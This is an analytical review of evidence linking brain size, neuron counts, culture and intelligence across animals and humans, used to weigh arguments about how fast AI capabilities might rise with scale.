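In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, testing 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes their two tasks. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it, and failed if it searched the old place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and social group size was not a strong predictor.

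Monkeys and apes account for much of this result. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyses the data and reports that they were the only group that did better than chance on the first task. The correlation with brain size was also significant within monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). The first task included only three bird species and six relatives of the lemurs, too few to rule out a modest link in those groups. Still, the study provides little evidence that the link holds across all mammals and birds.

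In both tasks, the animal only has to hold back a movement. This takes little self-control in the everyday sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* suggests that the cylinder may be a bad test for some animals. Parrots can wait longer than most species for a better reward, so a poor result with the cylinder may reflect how they approach the apparatus.

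Crows and their relatives are the clearest exception to the rule that absolute brain size predicts success. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that they did as well as great apes, despite much smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* found a high score in an even smaller songbird. The crows may do well because their forebrains hold many densely packed neurons. But *Bird brains* suggests that short distances between small neurons could also speed up processing, so neuron number may not be the only advantage. And if two species succeed on nearly every trial, the test can't show which is more capable.

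### A puzzle box for carnivores

*Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a 2016 experiment on carnivores that had a different result. Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a steel mesh box with food inside, scaled to the animal's body. Only 49 opened it, including nine of the 13 bears, seven of the 13 members of the raccoon family, six of the 25 members of the dog family, and none of the five mongooses. Animals that succeeded got faster with practice, which suggests they learned how the box worked.

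Species with large brains for their bodies did better (p = 0.013). Species with larger brains in absolute terms also tended to do better, but the link was not significant when the team left body mass out of the model (p = 0.14). Neither social group size nor manual dexterity significantly predicted success. The evidence for relative brain size is somewhat fragile, since the link narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052) when the team counted only each animal's first three attempts.

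Success at opening the box doesn't match neuron counts very well. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* found more cortical neurons in dogs than in the other carnivores it examined, including the brown bear. Yet bears opened the box far more often than animals in the dog family. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more neurons make an animal better at solving problems, because the zoo animals tested from the dog family were wild relatives of dogs, and a bear's paws and strength may suit the task.

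### New foods and new tricks in birds

Researchers measure problem solving in birds outside the laboratory by counting reports of innovations, such as eating a new food or finding a new way to get food. Birdwatchers and biologists have published these reports for decades, and researchers adjust each species' count for how often people study it. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that innovation rates rise with brain size relative to body size. They don't rise with absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have sizeable brains but few recorded innovations. In primates, innovation rates rise with both the absolute and relative size of the cortex.

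Daniel Sol and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the dispute by counting neurons in 111 bird species, 99 of which had innovation records. Species with more neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, innovated more, even after accounting for body size and shared ancestry. Innovation was less strongly linked to the number of neurons in the brainstem. Birds with many pallial neurons, such as parrots and crows, tend to have brains that are large in both absolute and relative terms, but in very big birds, extra brain mass adds few neurons. This explains why earlier studies got such different results with absolute and relative size.

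The innovative species also tend to develop for longer after hatching, so even here, more neurons come with more time to learn.

Laboratory work partly supports the field records. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that songbird species with more reports of new foraging techniques also solved more problems in captivity. Problem-solving scores also rose with both absolute and relative brain size. But *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between brain size and innovation in 144 species introduced to new regions (r = −0.046), though this simple correlation did not account for shared ancestry. The field records can also miss abilities that people rarely see. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* shows that birds from the group that includes ostriches and emus can solve a new problem when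 given one.

| Animals and test | Absolute brain size | Size relative to body | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primates, pooled laboratory tests | Good predictor | Poor predictor | Not tested |
| 36 mammals and birds, two self-control tasks | Best predictor | Weaker | Not tested |
| 39 carnivores, puzzle box | No significant link | Significant link | Not tested |
| Birds, innovations in the wild | No link in earlier work | Good predictor | Good predictor |
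| Songbirds, problems in captivity | Significant link | Significant link | Not tested |

The Astral Codex Ten essay on neuron count states that the number of cortical neurons predicts animal intelligence better than brain size or EQ. That would explain why absolute brain size predicts intelligence in primates, whose neuron numbers rise almost in proportion to brain mass, but not in other groups. But few studies have tested neuron number directly, and they don't all agree. Sol and colleagues cite a comparison of apes, crows and pigeons which concluded that neuron number is a poor predictor of how well an animal performs, though it may predict how fast the animal learns.

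*The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* combines 49 studies of how precisely 33 species of birds and mammals can tell quantities apart. The density of cortical neurons was one of the two strongest predictors of this precision, whereas in Sol's birds, innovation was lower in species with denser brains. The two studies measure different abilities, and the best predictor may depend on the task.

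### Breeding guppies for bigger brains

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues changed brain size directly, by breeding guppies, small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to body length. Nobody can weigh the brain of a living fish, so the team let each pair produce at least two clutches before killing and dissecting the parents. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure:

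1. They started with three groups of 75 pairs.
2. For each parent, they worked out how much heavier or lighter the brain was than expected for a fish of that length, and added the two parents' figures together.
3. In each group, the offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line and the offspring of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained line, which made six lines in total.
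4. In each later generation, they bred from the offspring of the 30 pairs with the highest totals for the large-brained lines, and the 30 with the lowest totals for the small-brained lines.

The brains quickly diverged in size. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9% difference after two generations and attributes it to a change in the activity of one gene. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a 13.6% difference by the fourth generation.

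In the first learning test, guppies had to use the number of symbols on a card to find food, and large-brained females did better than small-brained ones. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* cites a later test in which large-brained males also had an advantage. When the team put guppies in with predators, larger brains helped females survive but made no difference to males. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, a trade-off for their larger brains.

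Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the claim that larger brains had made the fish better learners. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that the critics were mistaken. The team's later work shows that selection changed more than the brain, which makes the question hard to settle. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) found that the large-brained lines also had a more "proactive" personality. A fish that explores quickly may find the food sooner without being a better learner. Large-brained males also had more pronounced sexual traits. Sharper eyesight could have helped in a test with printed symbols, but *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* found no difference in visual acuity between the lines.

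The guppies are still the best evidence that enlarging a brain can itself improve learning, but they provide very little evidence of how much. Their brain sizes differed by only 13.6%, or 0.055 orders of magnitude, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate the result 18 times as far on a log scale to reach a tenfold increase.

Dog breeding is a less controlled version of the same experiment. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* cites a study in which larger-brained breeds were better at holding back an action. But breeders also selected dogs for temperament and willingness to work with people, either of which could affect the result.

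### Sight, persistence and family trees

Part of a bigger brain may serve sharper senses or finer movements. DeCasien and colleagues report that the size of two visual structures explains about 35 to 45% of the differences in relative brain size among primates. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues give similar examples in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, from fish that sense electric fields and lizards with different numbers of legs. Better eyesight can raise scores on tests that rely on vision, so brain size and test scores could rise together even if reasoning did not improve. Van Schaik and colleagues nevertheless think the overall evidence shows a clear link between brain size and cognition, partly because larger-brained species are better at avoiding predators and surviving in new places.

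Differences in motivation can also affect the results. Deaner and colleagues had to leave squirrel monkeys out of one ranking because most of them never attempted the problem. *In what sense are dogs special?* cites researchers who suspected that the meerkats that succeeded in their experiment were more persistent, and not necessarily cleverer. The puzzle-box data offer some support for this, because among species with at least three animals tested, those that worked at the box longer were more likely to open it. Brain size still predicted success after the analysis accounted for working time, so persistence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

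Related species also aren't independent evidence. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all inherited large brains from a common ancestor, and may have inherited their test-solving abilities from it too. Their high scores might therefore reflect a single evolutionary change that included both. *The evolution of primate short-term memory* (2022) tested 421 animals from 41 species and found that ancestry contributed considerably more to memory performance than ecology or social life did. Researchers can correct for ancestry statistically, but this leaves few independent cases among the largest-brained animals, where forecasters most need data.

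Some rankings also rest on very few animals. In one of Deaner's memory rankings, the orangutan genus came first based on a single animal. Gorillas ranked level with mangabeys, which are much smaller monkeys, based on one young gorilla.

Research on bees shows how much comparisons between species depend on the choice of test. A honeybee has about a million neurons, yet Martin Giurfa and colleagues (2001) trained honeybees to pick whichever of two patterns matched one they had just seen. The bees could then apply the rule to new patterns, and bees that had learned it with smells could apply it to colours. Psychologists have used similar problems, such as picking the odd one out of three objects, to compare monkeys and apes. If a researcher records only whether a species can learn such a rule, a bee may get the same mark as an ape, even though apes can do many things that bees can't.

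### Why a ranking does not give a slope

Deaner and colleagues calculated the primate scores from rankings alone. When chimpanzees beat macaques by 87% to 61%, for example, the model used only the fact that chimpanzees came first. To turn ranks into numbers, the team had to assume that general ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. This is a sensible way to compare genera, but the distances between their scores depend partly on the assumption. If the true ability of the great apes were ten times further above that of monkeys, the scores would not change as long as the order in every test stayed the same.

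Percentages keep more information, but they depend on how hard the test is. A standard formula in psychology gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the animal's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. The table applies this formula to two imaginary species with abilities of 0 and 2.

| Test | Difficulty | Weaker species | Stronger species | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
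| Easy | −2 | 88% | 98% | 10 |
| Medium | 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| Hard | 5 | 1% | 5% | 4 |

The two species differ by two units in every row, but the gap between their scores varies more than tenfold. A researcher who knows the formula can recover the two-unit difference, but these units have no known relation to IQ points or to the range of economic tasks an AI system can do.

Some of the studies estimate a slope in units of this kind, but the estimates tend to be imprecise. In the carnivore experiment, which used a single puzzle box, the estimated effect of brain size was 8.5 units with body mass held constant. The 95% interval ran from 1.3 to 16.3, so its top is more than 12 times its bottom.

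A few abilities have natural units. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* uses the Weber fraction, which is roughly the smallest proportional difference an animal can reliably notice. An animal with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can barely tell 10 items from 12. Researchers can meaningfully say that one species is twice as precise as another on this scale, but not how much general problem-solving ability the extra precision corresponds to.

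One way to make the scales comparable would be to measure the gap between species in standard deviations (SDs) of one species' scores. The chimpanzees' lead of 26 percentage points on the memory test would be two SDs if individual macaques' scores had an SD of 13 points, but only one if the SD were 26. Estimating that spread takes far more animals than the two macaques in that experiment or the five per species typical of the puzzle-box study. So far, humans are the only species in which large numbers of individuals have taken the same broad set of tests.

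## Why humans outdo chimpanzees: brain size, brain design or culture

A human brain is a little over three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have landed on the Moon while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. If brain size accounts for most of that difference in ability, a modest increase in the size of an AI system could have a similarly dramatic effect.

Developers can make such increases quickly. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman cited estimates that spending on training was doubling every six months, hardware efficiency every two years and algorithmic efficiency in less than a year. Together, those rates increase effective compute at least elevenfold each year. Tripling a model's size takes nine times the compute if its training data grow in proportion, so at that pace developers could do it in less than a year.

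The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is the best-known biological argument for a fast takeoff. Its weakness is that much more than brain size changed after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Childhood got longer, the brain's design may have improved, and people began to pass on what they learned. Forecasters disagree about which of these changes mattered most, so they also disagree about what to expect from AI.

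### How much bigger the human brain is

The size of the gap depends on the measure. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, says that humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as the other great apes, or about 8 billion more. The counts in the earlier comparison of species give a slightly larger ratio. Cannell's broader estimate is that humans use perhaps ten times as much effective training compute. A brain three times as large and a childhood that gives the higher brain areas twice as long to learn account for a factor of six, and changes in design account for the rest.

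| Measure | Human compared with chimpanzee | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical neurons | 2 to 2.7 times | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Brain mass | 3.3 times | 0.5 |
| Cortical synapses | 3.4 to 4.6 times | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Brain size multiplied by learning time | 6 times | 0.8 |
| Effective training compute (Cannell) | 10 times | 1.0 |

The synapse estimate extrapolates from temporal-lobe counts to the whole cortex. A forecaster who attributes the whole difference in ability to extra neurons will get a slope two to three times as steep as one who attributes it to Cannell's full factor of ten.

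### A bigger brain and a longer childhood

Shulman thinks a "brute force story" can explain much of what is different about humans. Our brains look like scaled-up primate brains, as Herculano-Houzel argues, and our childhoods are unusually long. In AI terms, the human brain is a bigger model trained for longer. Shulman finds this plausible partly because AI systems have repeatedly gained new abilities when scaled up in the same way, including abilities that sceptics had said they could never have.

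Shulman argues that most animals haven't evolved bigger brains and longer childhoods because, for them, the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. An animal with a 50% chance of dying in any three months has only a one in 1,024 chance of surviving for 30 months, so it would probably die before benefiting from a long childhood. Our ancestors were large, long-lived animals that developed language and technology. Adults could teach children useful skills, which made a brain more useful, and hunting and cooking provided the energy to run it. Better brains then led to better technology, which made still bigger brains worthwhile.

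Shulman's explanation therefore includes changes in motivation as well as brain size, since humans copy each other more than other primates do and keep playing as adults. But these changes are closer to adjustments to an existing brain design than to a new kind of brain.

AI developers face none of the risks, such as predation, that make a long childhood a bad strategy for animals. The cost of training rises roughly in proportion to its length. Shulman adds that, under the scaling rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, a brain of human size should get many millions of years of education. If each of 100 trillion synapses counts as a parameter, the rule calls for 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take about 63 million years at one token per second.

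A rough calculation using a scaling formula for language models suggests that a longer childhood or better lessons could have mattered more than extra neurons. Thirty years contain about a billion seconds. If each second counts as one token and the brain has 100 trillion parameters, the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues adds 1.06 to the loss for limited data and only 0.0065 for limited size. Tripling the size of the brain would then reduce the loss by 0.002, while doubling the learning time would reduce it by 0.24. These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because people learn far more from each word than language models do, and a second of experience contains more information than a single word.

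### A better design

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic". Organ size can evolve quickly under strong selection pressure, so if the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had only needed to quadruple in size, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

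Brain size can change fast, as the guppy experiments showed, but the human line took at least two million years to triple its brain, or about a thousandth of a percent per generation. Evolution enlarges a brain only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The slow pace could mean that our ancestors had to wait for better algorithms, or that bigger brains weren't worthwhile until there was enough food, technology and teaching to make use of them. The slow pace therefore fits Shulman's explanation as well as Yudkowsky's.

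Yudkowsky has a better argument based on energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had little value, evolution would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. But brains in the human line grew, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient light bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting. If that is right, there may be no meaningful way to say how much of the human advantage came from size and how much from design, because each increased the value of the other.

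Yudkowsky also sees no sign of diminishing returns, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the usual dates, each step took roughly two million years. He admits the comparison is "incredibly oversimplified" and that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time. Stronger selection in the later period could have hidden diminishing returns.

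Yudkowsky cites the modest growth in brain size against the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. Evolution clearly produced human intelligence without making the brain a hundred times larger, but a single fourfold increase can't rule out an exponential relationship. If every further step in ability took another fourfold increase, ability would rise steadily while hardware grew exponentially. Yudkowsky concedes that the comparison provides very little quantitative evidence about what a larger brain would gain with the same algorithms.

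### Culture as a gain that happens once

No individual human could invent a spacecraft from scratch. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and each of us learns from people who learned from others. If our numbers and shared learning explain most of what humans have achieved, the gap between a single human brain and a chimpanzee's may be much smaller than the Moon landing suggests. A species can also start accumulating knowledge only once, so we should not expect an AI that surpasses humans to make another gain of the same kind.

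Cannell holds a version of this view despite the estimate of ten times the training compute. A chimpanzee learns from its own lifetime, while a human's education condenses the experience of earlier generations. On this view, the useful data available to each person grow with the population. Cannell expects larger brains to bring new skills and more wisdom, but not necessarily another change as profound as language. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also treats culture as a one-off change. Before culture, only genes carried information from one generation to the next, and most of what an animal learned was lost when it died.

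A small improvement in copying can have a large effect on culture. If learners copy a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) generations, counting the inventor's. That is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A species whose members get only slightly better at learning from each other could therefore start to accumulate skills quite suddenly.

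History gives some evidence that population matters as well as brains. Shulman cites an economist's work on regions that had little contact with each other for thousands of years. Technology advanced fastest in Eurasia, the largest connected region, and people in isolated Tasmania even lost some fishing techniques. Archaeologists dispute why the Tasmanians stopped fishing, and the continents differed in many ways besides population. But people everywhere have essentially the same brains, so differences in brain size can't explain the pattern.

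Yudkowsky objects that culture depends on individual intelligence. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if engineers could transfer skills directly between their brains. Attempts to teach apes also suggest that access to human culture is not enough without a brain that can absorb it. According to Lancaster, trained apes can learn an impressive number of symbols and string several together, but they can't embed one phrase inside another as humans do, and they don't show a child's endless urge to ask questions.

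Yudkowsky also doubts that humans have gained most of the possible benefit from sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems could copy them exactly, so we may be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". He considers the reply that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than any later improvement, because even slow, imperfect sharing adds up over centuries. The printing press is some evidence against that reply, since enormous progress followed it even though it came long after speech and writing.

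### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that humans became dominant abruptly but denies that AI has to do the same. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his argument from the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution selects for reproductive success, and for most of history it put little pressure on animals to become good at science, technology or culture. Chimpanzees are bad at these things because evolution did not select for them. When such skills began to matter for survival, evolution improved them rapidly, but perhaps without any sudden jump.

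AI developers want useful systems from the start. If some general ability is valuable, they should pursue it early, when AI can manage only a weak version, and then improve it step by step. Christiano therefore expects AI to be very useful before it is overwhelmingly powerful, and predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. He calls this a slow takeoff, though it would be far faster than any economic growth in history.

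One reason to take this seriously is that the gap between humans and chimpanzees looks smaller on tasks that matter to chimpanzees. Christiano thinks humans are still clearly better at those tasks, but by much less than at building rockets.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, points out that the argument depends on two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along, and the second is that AI developers will not overlook something comparably important. Ngo gave the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%.

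On whether evolution missed an easy opportunity, Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture:

- Culture may be of little use until an animal has good enough memory, social skills and copying accuracy (40%).
- It may be useful to the group, but evolution selects mainly among individuals, and language is no use to a lone speaker (45%).
- The necessary skills may be too complex to evolve without a lot of earlier development (15%).

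Only the explanation about groups and individuals clearly supports Christiano's view. The other explanations imply that a learning system can improve for a long time and then improve a lot all at once, whatever its designers intend.

AI developers have also overlooked important ideas. Ngo's example is neural networks, which the field largely dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers may also struggle to specify the ability they want, and instead train on whatever is easiest to measure. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the argument is a reply to a reply and the whole comparison could mislead in many other ways.

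*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a different objection. Evolution works in small steps, so if it produced a rapid rise in intelligence, some slight changes in design must make a big difference to ability. A developer who aims directly at intelligence is looking for such changes and should be more likely than evolution to find one. The essay still treats this as weak evidence, because nobody knows how AI developers' route will differ from evolution's.

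In a later debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky similarly argues that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it turned an ape into a human with relatively few genetic changes, so a small change in design can produce much wider abilities. This shows that such changes exist, but not that AI developers will come across one suddenly, or that they won't already have got much of the benefit in some other way.

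### Apes against toddlers

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, even young children should do better at everything. If humans are mainly better at learning from others, young children should do better at social skills but not yet at much else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving apes and children the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing the right tool. Six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days.

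| Group | Number tested | Average age | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | 2.5 years | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 10 years | 68% | 33 to 36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 6 years | 59% | 33 to 36% |

Chimpanzees beat the children at following a reward when its container moved, adding up quantities, and using a stick to reach food. The children were better at using a sound or a shape to work out where a reward was, and at judging in advance which tool would work. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the human advantage begins with social learning, and that other abilities develop from it as children absorb the knowledge around them.

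The scores on the physical tasks are evidence against a simple effect of size. At two and a half, a child's brain has reached about four-fifths of its adult size and is more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. However, the chimpanzees were ten years old, four times the children's age, so matching them after so little experience could be a sign of greater general ability. The social tasks also somewhat favoured the children, because a human experimenter tested everyone. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces that problem but doesn't eliminate it.

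The tests may also be insensitive to brain size. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes, though a baboon's brain weighs only a third as much as a chimpanzee's. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported similar results for ravens, whose brains are far smaller. If the tests can't distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence about the effect of size. Great apes did outperform monkeys in Deaner's pooled experiments, so these 16 tasks are probably too easy or too few to detect the difference.

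Better social learning may also lead to better individual problem solving. Orangutans in Sumatra are more sociable than those in Borneo, so they have more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two species in zoos, under similar living conditions, and found that the Sumatran animals were better at solving problems. They were also more cautious and less rough with objects, which may have helped. If selection for social learning also improves general ability, it is hard to treat culture and intelligence as rival explanations.

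### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Geneticists have begun to find out how the human cortex became so large. Before birth, stem cells called apical progenitors line the fluid-filled cavity inside the developing brain. Some of their offspring move outwards and become basal progenitors, which multiply and produce neurons. A much larger cortex needs more basal progenitors, and enough apical progenitors to keep supplying them.

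In *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) studied two neighbouring genes that only humans have. They added the genes' products to brain tissue from mouse embryos, and the genes to chimpanzee organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. NOTCH2NLB made the apical progenitors multiply, and NBPF14 made more of their offspring leave the cavity wall. In the mouse tissue, 43% of the offspring still touched the wall after a day, compared with 66% without NBPF14. When both genes were active, basal progenitors increased in number and the apical progenitors kept renewing themselves.

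The evidence for another human gene, ARHGAP11B, is stronger. When researchers gave it to marmosets, which are small monkeys, the fetuses developed a larger cortex with folds that marmosets normally lack. A few genetic changes may therefore have enlarged the human cortex without redesigning its circuits.

Anatomy also suggests that the human cortex has more of the same repeating units as other apes, not more complicated ones. According to Lancaster, it has the same layers and the same types of cell in similar proportions, and there is no confirmed type of neuron that only humans have. Other primates also seem to have counterparts of the main human language areas. But human neurons have longer and more branched dendrites than chimpanzee neurons in every area that researchers have compared, and a difference in how synapses change during learning might not be visible in the anatomy.

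The genetic evidence also has limits. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) lists at least five families of duplicated genes that may have helped expand the human frontal cortex. One of them, SRGAP2C, slows the maturing of synapses and increases their density, which looks more like a change in learning than in size. The study also found that the NOTCH2NL family probably expanded separately in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, so extra copies alone can't explain why humans are different.

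The timing also fits only loosely. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* dates ARHGAP11B to about five million years ago, but most of the growth in the cortex happened in the last two million. Since geneticists have concentrated on genes active in progenitor cells, they were more likely to find genes that affect the number of neurons than genes that affect how neurons learn. None of these experiments tested whether the extra cortex made an animal cleverer.

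### Large skulls and late inventions

Human brains reached roughly their present size long before people did most of the things that set us apart. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains within today's size range. Beads and engraved pigments became more common around 100,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Neanderthals never farmed, though their brains may have been even larger than ours, as Yudkowsky notes.

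The delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that a big enough brain quickly leads to advanced technology. One possible explanation is that the brain's design kept improving. Early *Homo sapiens* had longer, lower skulls than people today. The rounder modern shape became established only within about the last 100,000 years, and it could reflect a reorganised brain.

Accumulated culture better explains the later part of the delay. Some human populations have been largely separate for more than 100,000 years, yet children from all of them can learn to read, write and do mathematics, so their common ancestors probably had most of that capacity already. Farming also arose independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, much too quickly for the same genetic improvement to have spread to all of them. A warmer, steadier climate and larger populations are more likely causes.

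For most of those 300,000 years, then, people with large brains lived in small groups and lost skills nearly as fast as they invented them. AI developers don't have that problem, because they can store everything a system produces and run as many copies as their hardware allows. So the delay in human history is a poor guide to how long AI would take to make use of a new ability.

### What follows for AI

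| Main cause of the human advantage | What to expect from AI |
|---|---|
| Size and training time | Large gains from each tenfold increase in compute, with no reason to stop at the human level |
| Better design | Sudden gains when someone finds a better algorithm, especially if plenty of hardware is already available |
| Accumulated culture | No second gain of the same kind, since AI already learns from human writing |
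| A change in what evolution selected for | Fairly steady progress, with large economic effects before AI surpasses people at everything |

The evidence best fits a mixture of brain size and culture. Culture explains why people with the same brains went from stone tools to spacecraft, and why toddlers outdo apes mainly in social tasks. A larger brain, a longer childhood and probably some changes in design explain why humans can absorb culture and apes can't. Christiano's argument is compatible with any mixture of these causes, because it concerns how abruptly the abilities appeared.

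If culture explains much of the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements, that gap greatly overstates how much ability a bigger brain provides. For example, if culture accounts for half of the difference between a modern adult and a chimpanzee, a forecaster's estimate of how much ability rises with brain size and training also falls by half. Forecasters such as Tom Davidson, who use the comparison to estimate AI takeoff speed, have to choose culture's share largely by judgement.

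Even if culture played a large role, takeoff could still be fast. AI companies can copy a trained model without errors, so p in the formula for passing on skills is effectively 1. A discovery by one copy can also reach millions of others as soon as developers add it to their instructions or training. Human writing gave AI a one-time head start, but AI systems could add to that knowledge at a speed unprecedented in human evolution.

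## Brain volume and intelligence among people

People share one basic brain design and nearly all grow up with access to human culture, so comparing them with each other avoids many of the problems of comparing humans with chimpanzees. Researchers have also scanned the brains of tens of thousands of people who took intelligence tests, so they can estimate the effect of size in IQ points. But human brains vary little in size, so these studies cover only a small part of the range that matters for forecasting.

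The scanners use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which distinguishes brain tissue from fluid and bone. Researchers summarise the link between volume and test scores as a correlation, written r. It is 0 if volume doesn't help predict scores and 1 if it predicts them perfectly.

### How strong the link is

In 1991 Willerman and colleagues reported a correlation between brain volume and intelligence of 0.51 in 20 men and 0.33 in 20 women. Later, larger studies found weaker correlations. McDaniel pooled the available studies in 2005 and got 0.33, and Jakob Pietschnig's team got 0.24 from a larger pool in 2015.

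Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, extended the pool to 194 samples with 26,764 people. The correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.24 in healthy people and 0.21 in patients. To see how much this depended on their own choices, they repeated the analysis in 432 defensible ways, varying such things as the ages included and the statistical corrections. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. None reached the true value of about 0.40 that Gignac and Bates had argued for in 2017, based on studies with the best tests.

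Publication bias raises these estimates because researchers are more likely to report strong correlations than weak ones. Among the healthy samples, the average correlation was 0.25 in published reports but 0.21 in figures that researchers supplied privately. Poor tests lower the estimates because a short or narrow test measures intelligence with a lot of random error. The correlation was 0.31 in samples with excellent tests and 0.19 in samples with good ones. It was 0.33 with the weakest tests, but only seven samples used them. Pietschnig and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper limit because of publication bias. That may be right for test scores, but the correlation with the underlying ability could still be higher.

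In *Are bigger brains smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues avoided publication bias by registering their analysis plan in advance. They used data from 13,608 people in UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers. Brain volume and intelligence test scores correlated at 0.19 after the team controlled for sex, age, height and ancestry. The main test had 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and when people took it again, their two scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. In a manuscript version, the team corrected for this unreliability by dividing 0.19 by 0.60, which gives 0.32. The standard correction divides by the square root of the correlation between the two scores, which gives 0.23 to 0.25.

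*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) estimated the general factor *g* from four different tests, which removes much of the random error of any single test. In 18,426 people, the correlation between *g* and brain volume was 0.276.

A more recent analysis, *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024), combined data from UK Biobank and two Scottish studies to look at the cortex alone. *g* correlated at 0.178 with the volume of the cortex, 0.154 with its surface area and 0.073 with its thickness. *General and specific patterns of cortical gene expression as spatial correlates* gives almost the same figure for volume, 0.180. These correlations are lower than Cox's, probably partly because the team used a *g* score for each person, which still contains some measurement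 error.

| Study | People | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues | 23,403 | Brain volume and IQ in healthy samples | 0.24 |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | Brain volume and one short test | 0.19 |
| Cox and colleagues | 18,426 | Brain volume and *g* from four tests | 0.28 |
| Moodie and colleagues | 38,379 | Volume of the cortex and *g* from 5 to 13 tests | 0.18 |

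These studies share many participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were independent. UK Biobank supplied everyone in two of them, nearly everyone in Moodie's and about 8,000 people in Pietschnig's pooled sample. Its scanned volunteers are over 40, better off than average and almost all of European descent. Still, the many small studies from elsewhere also point to a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3.

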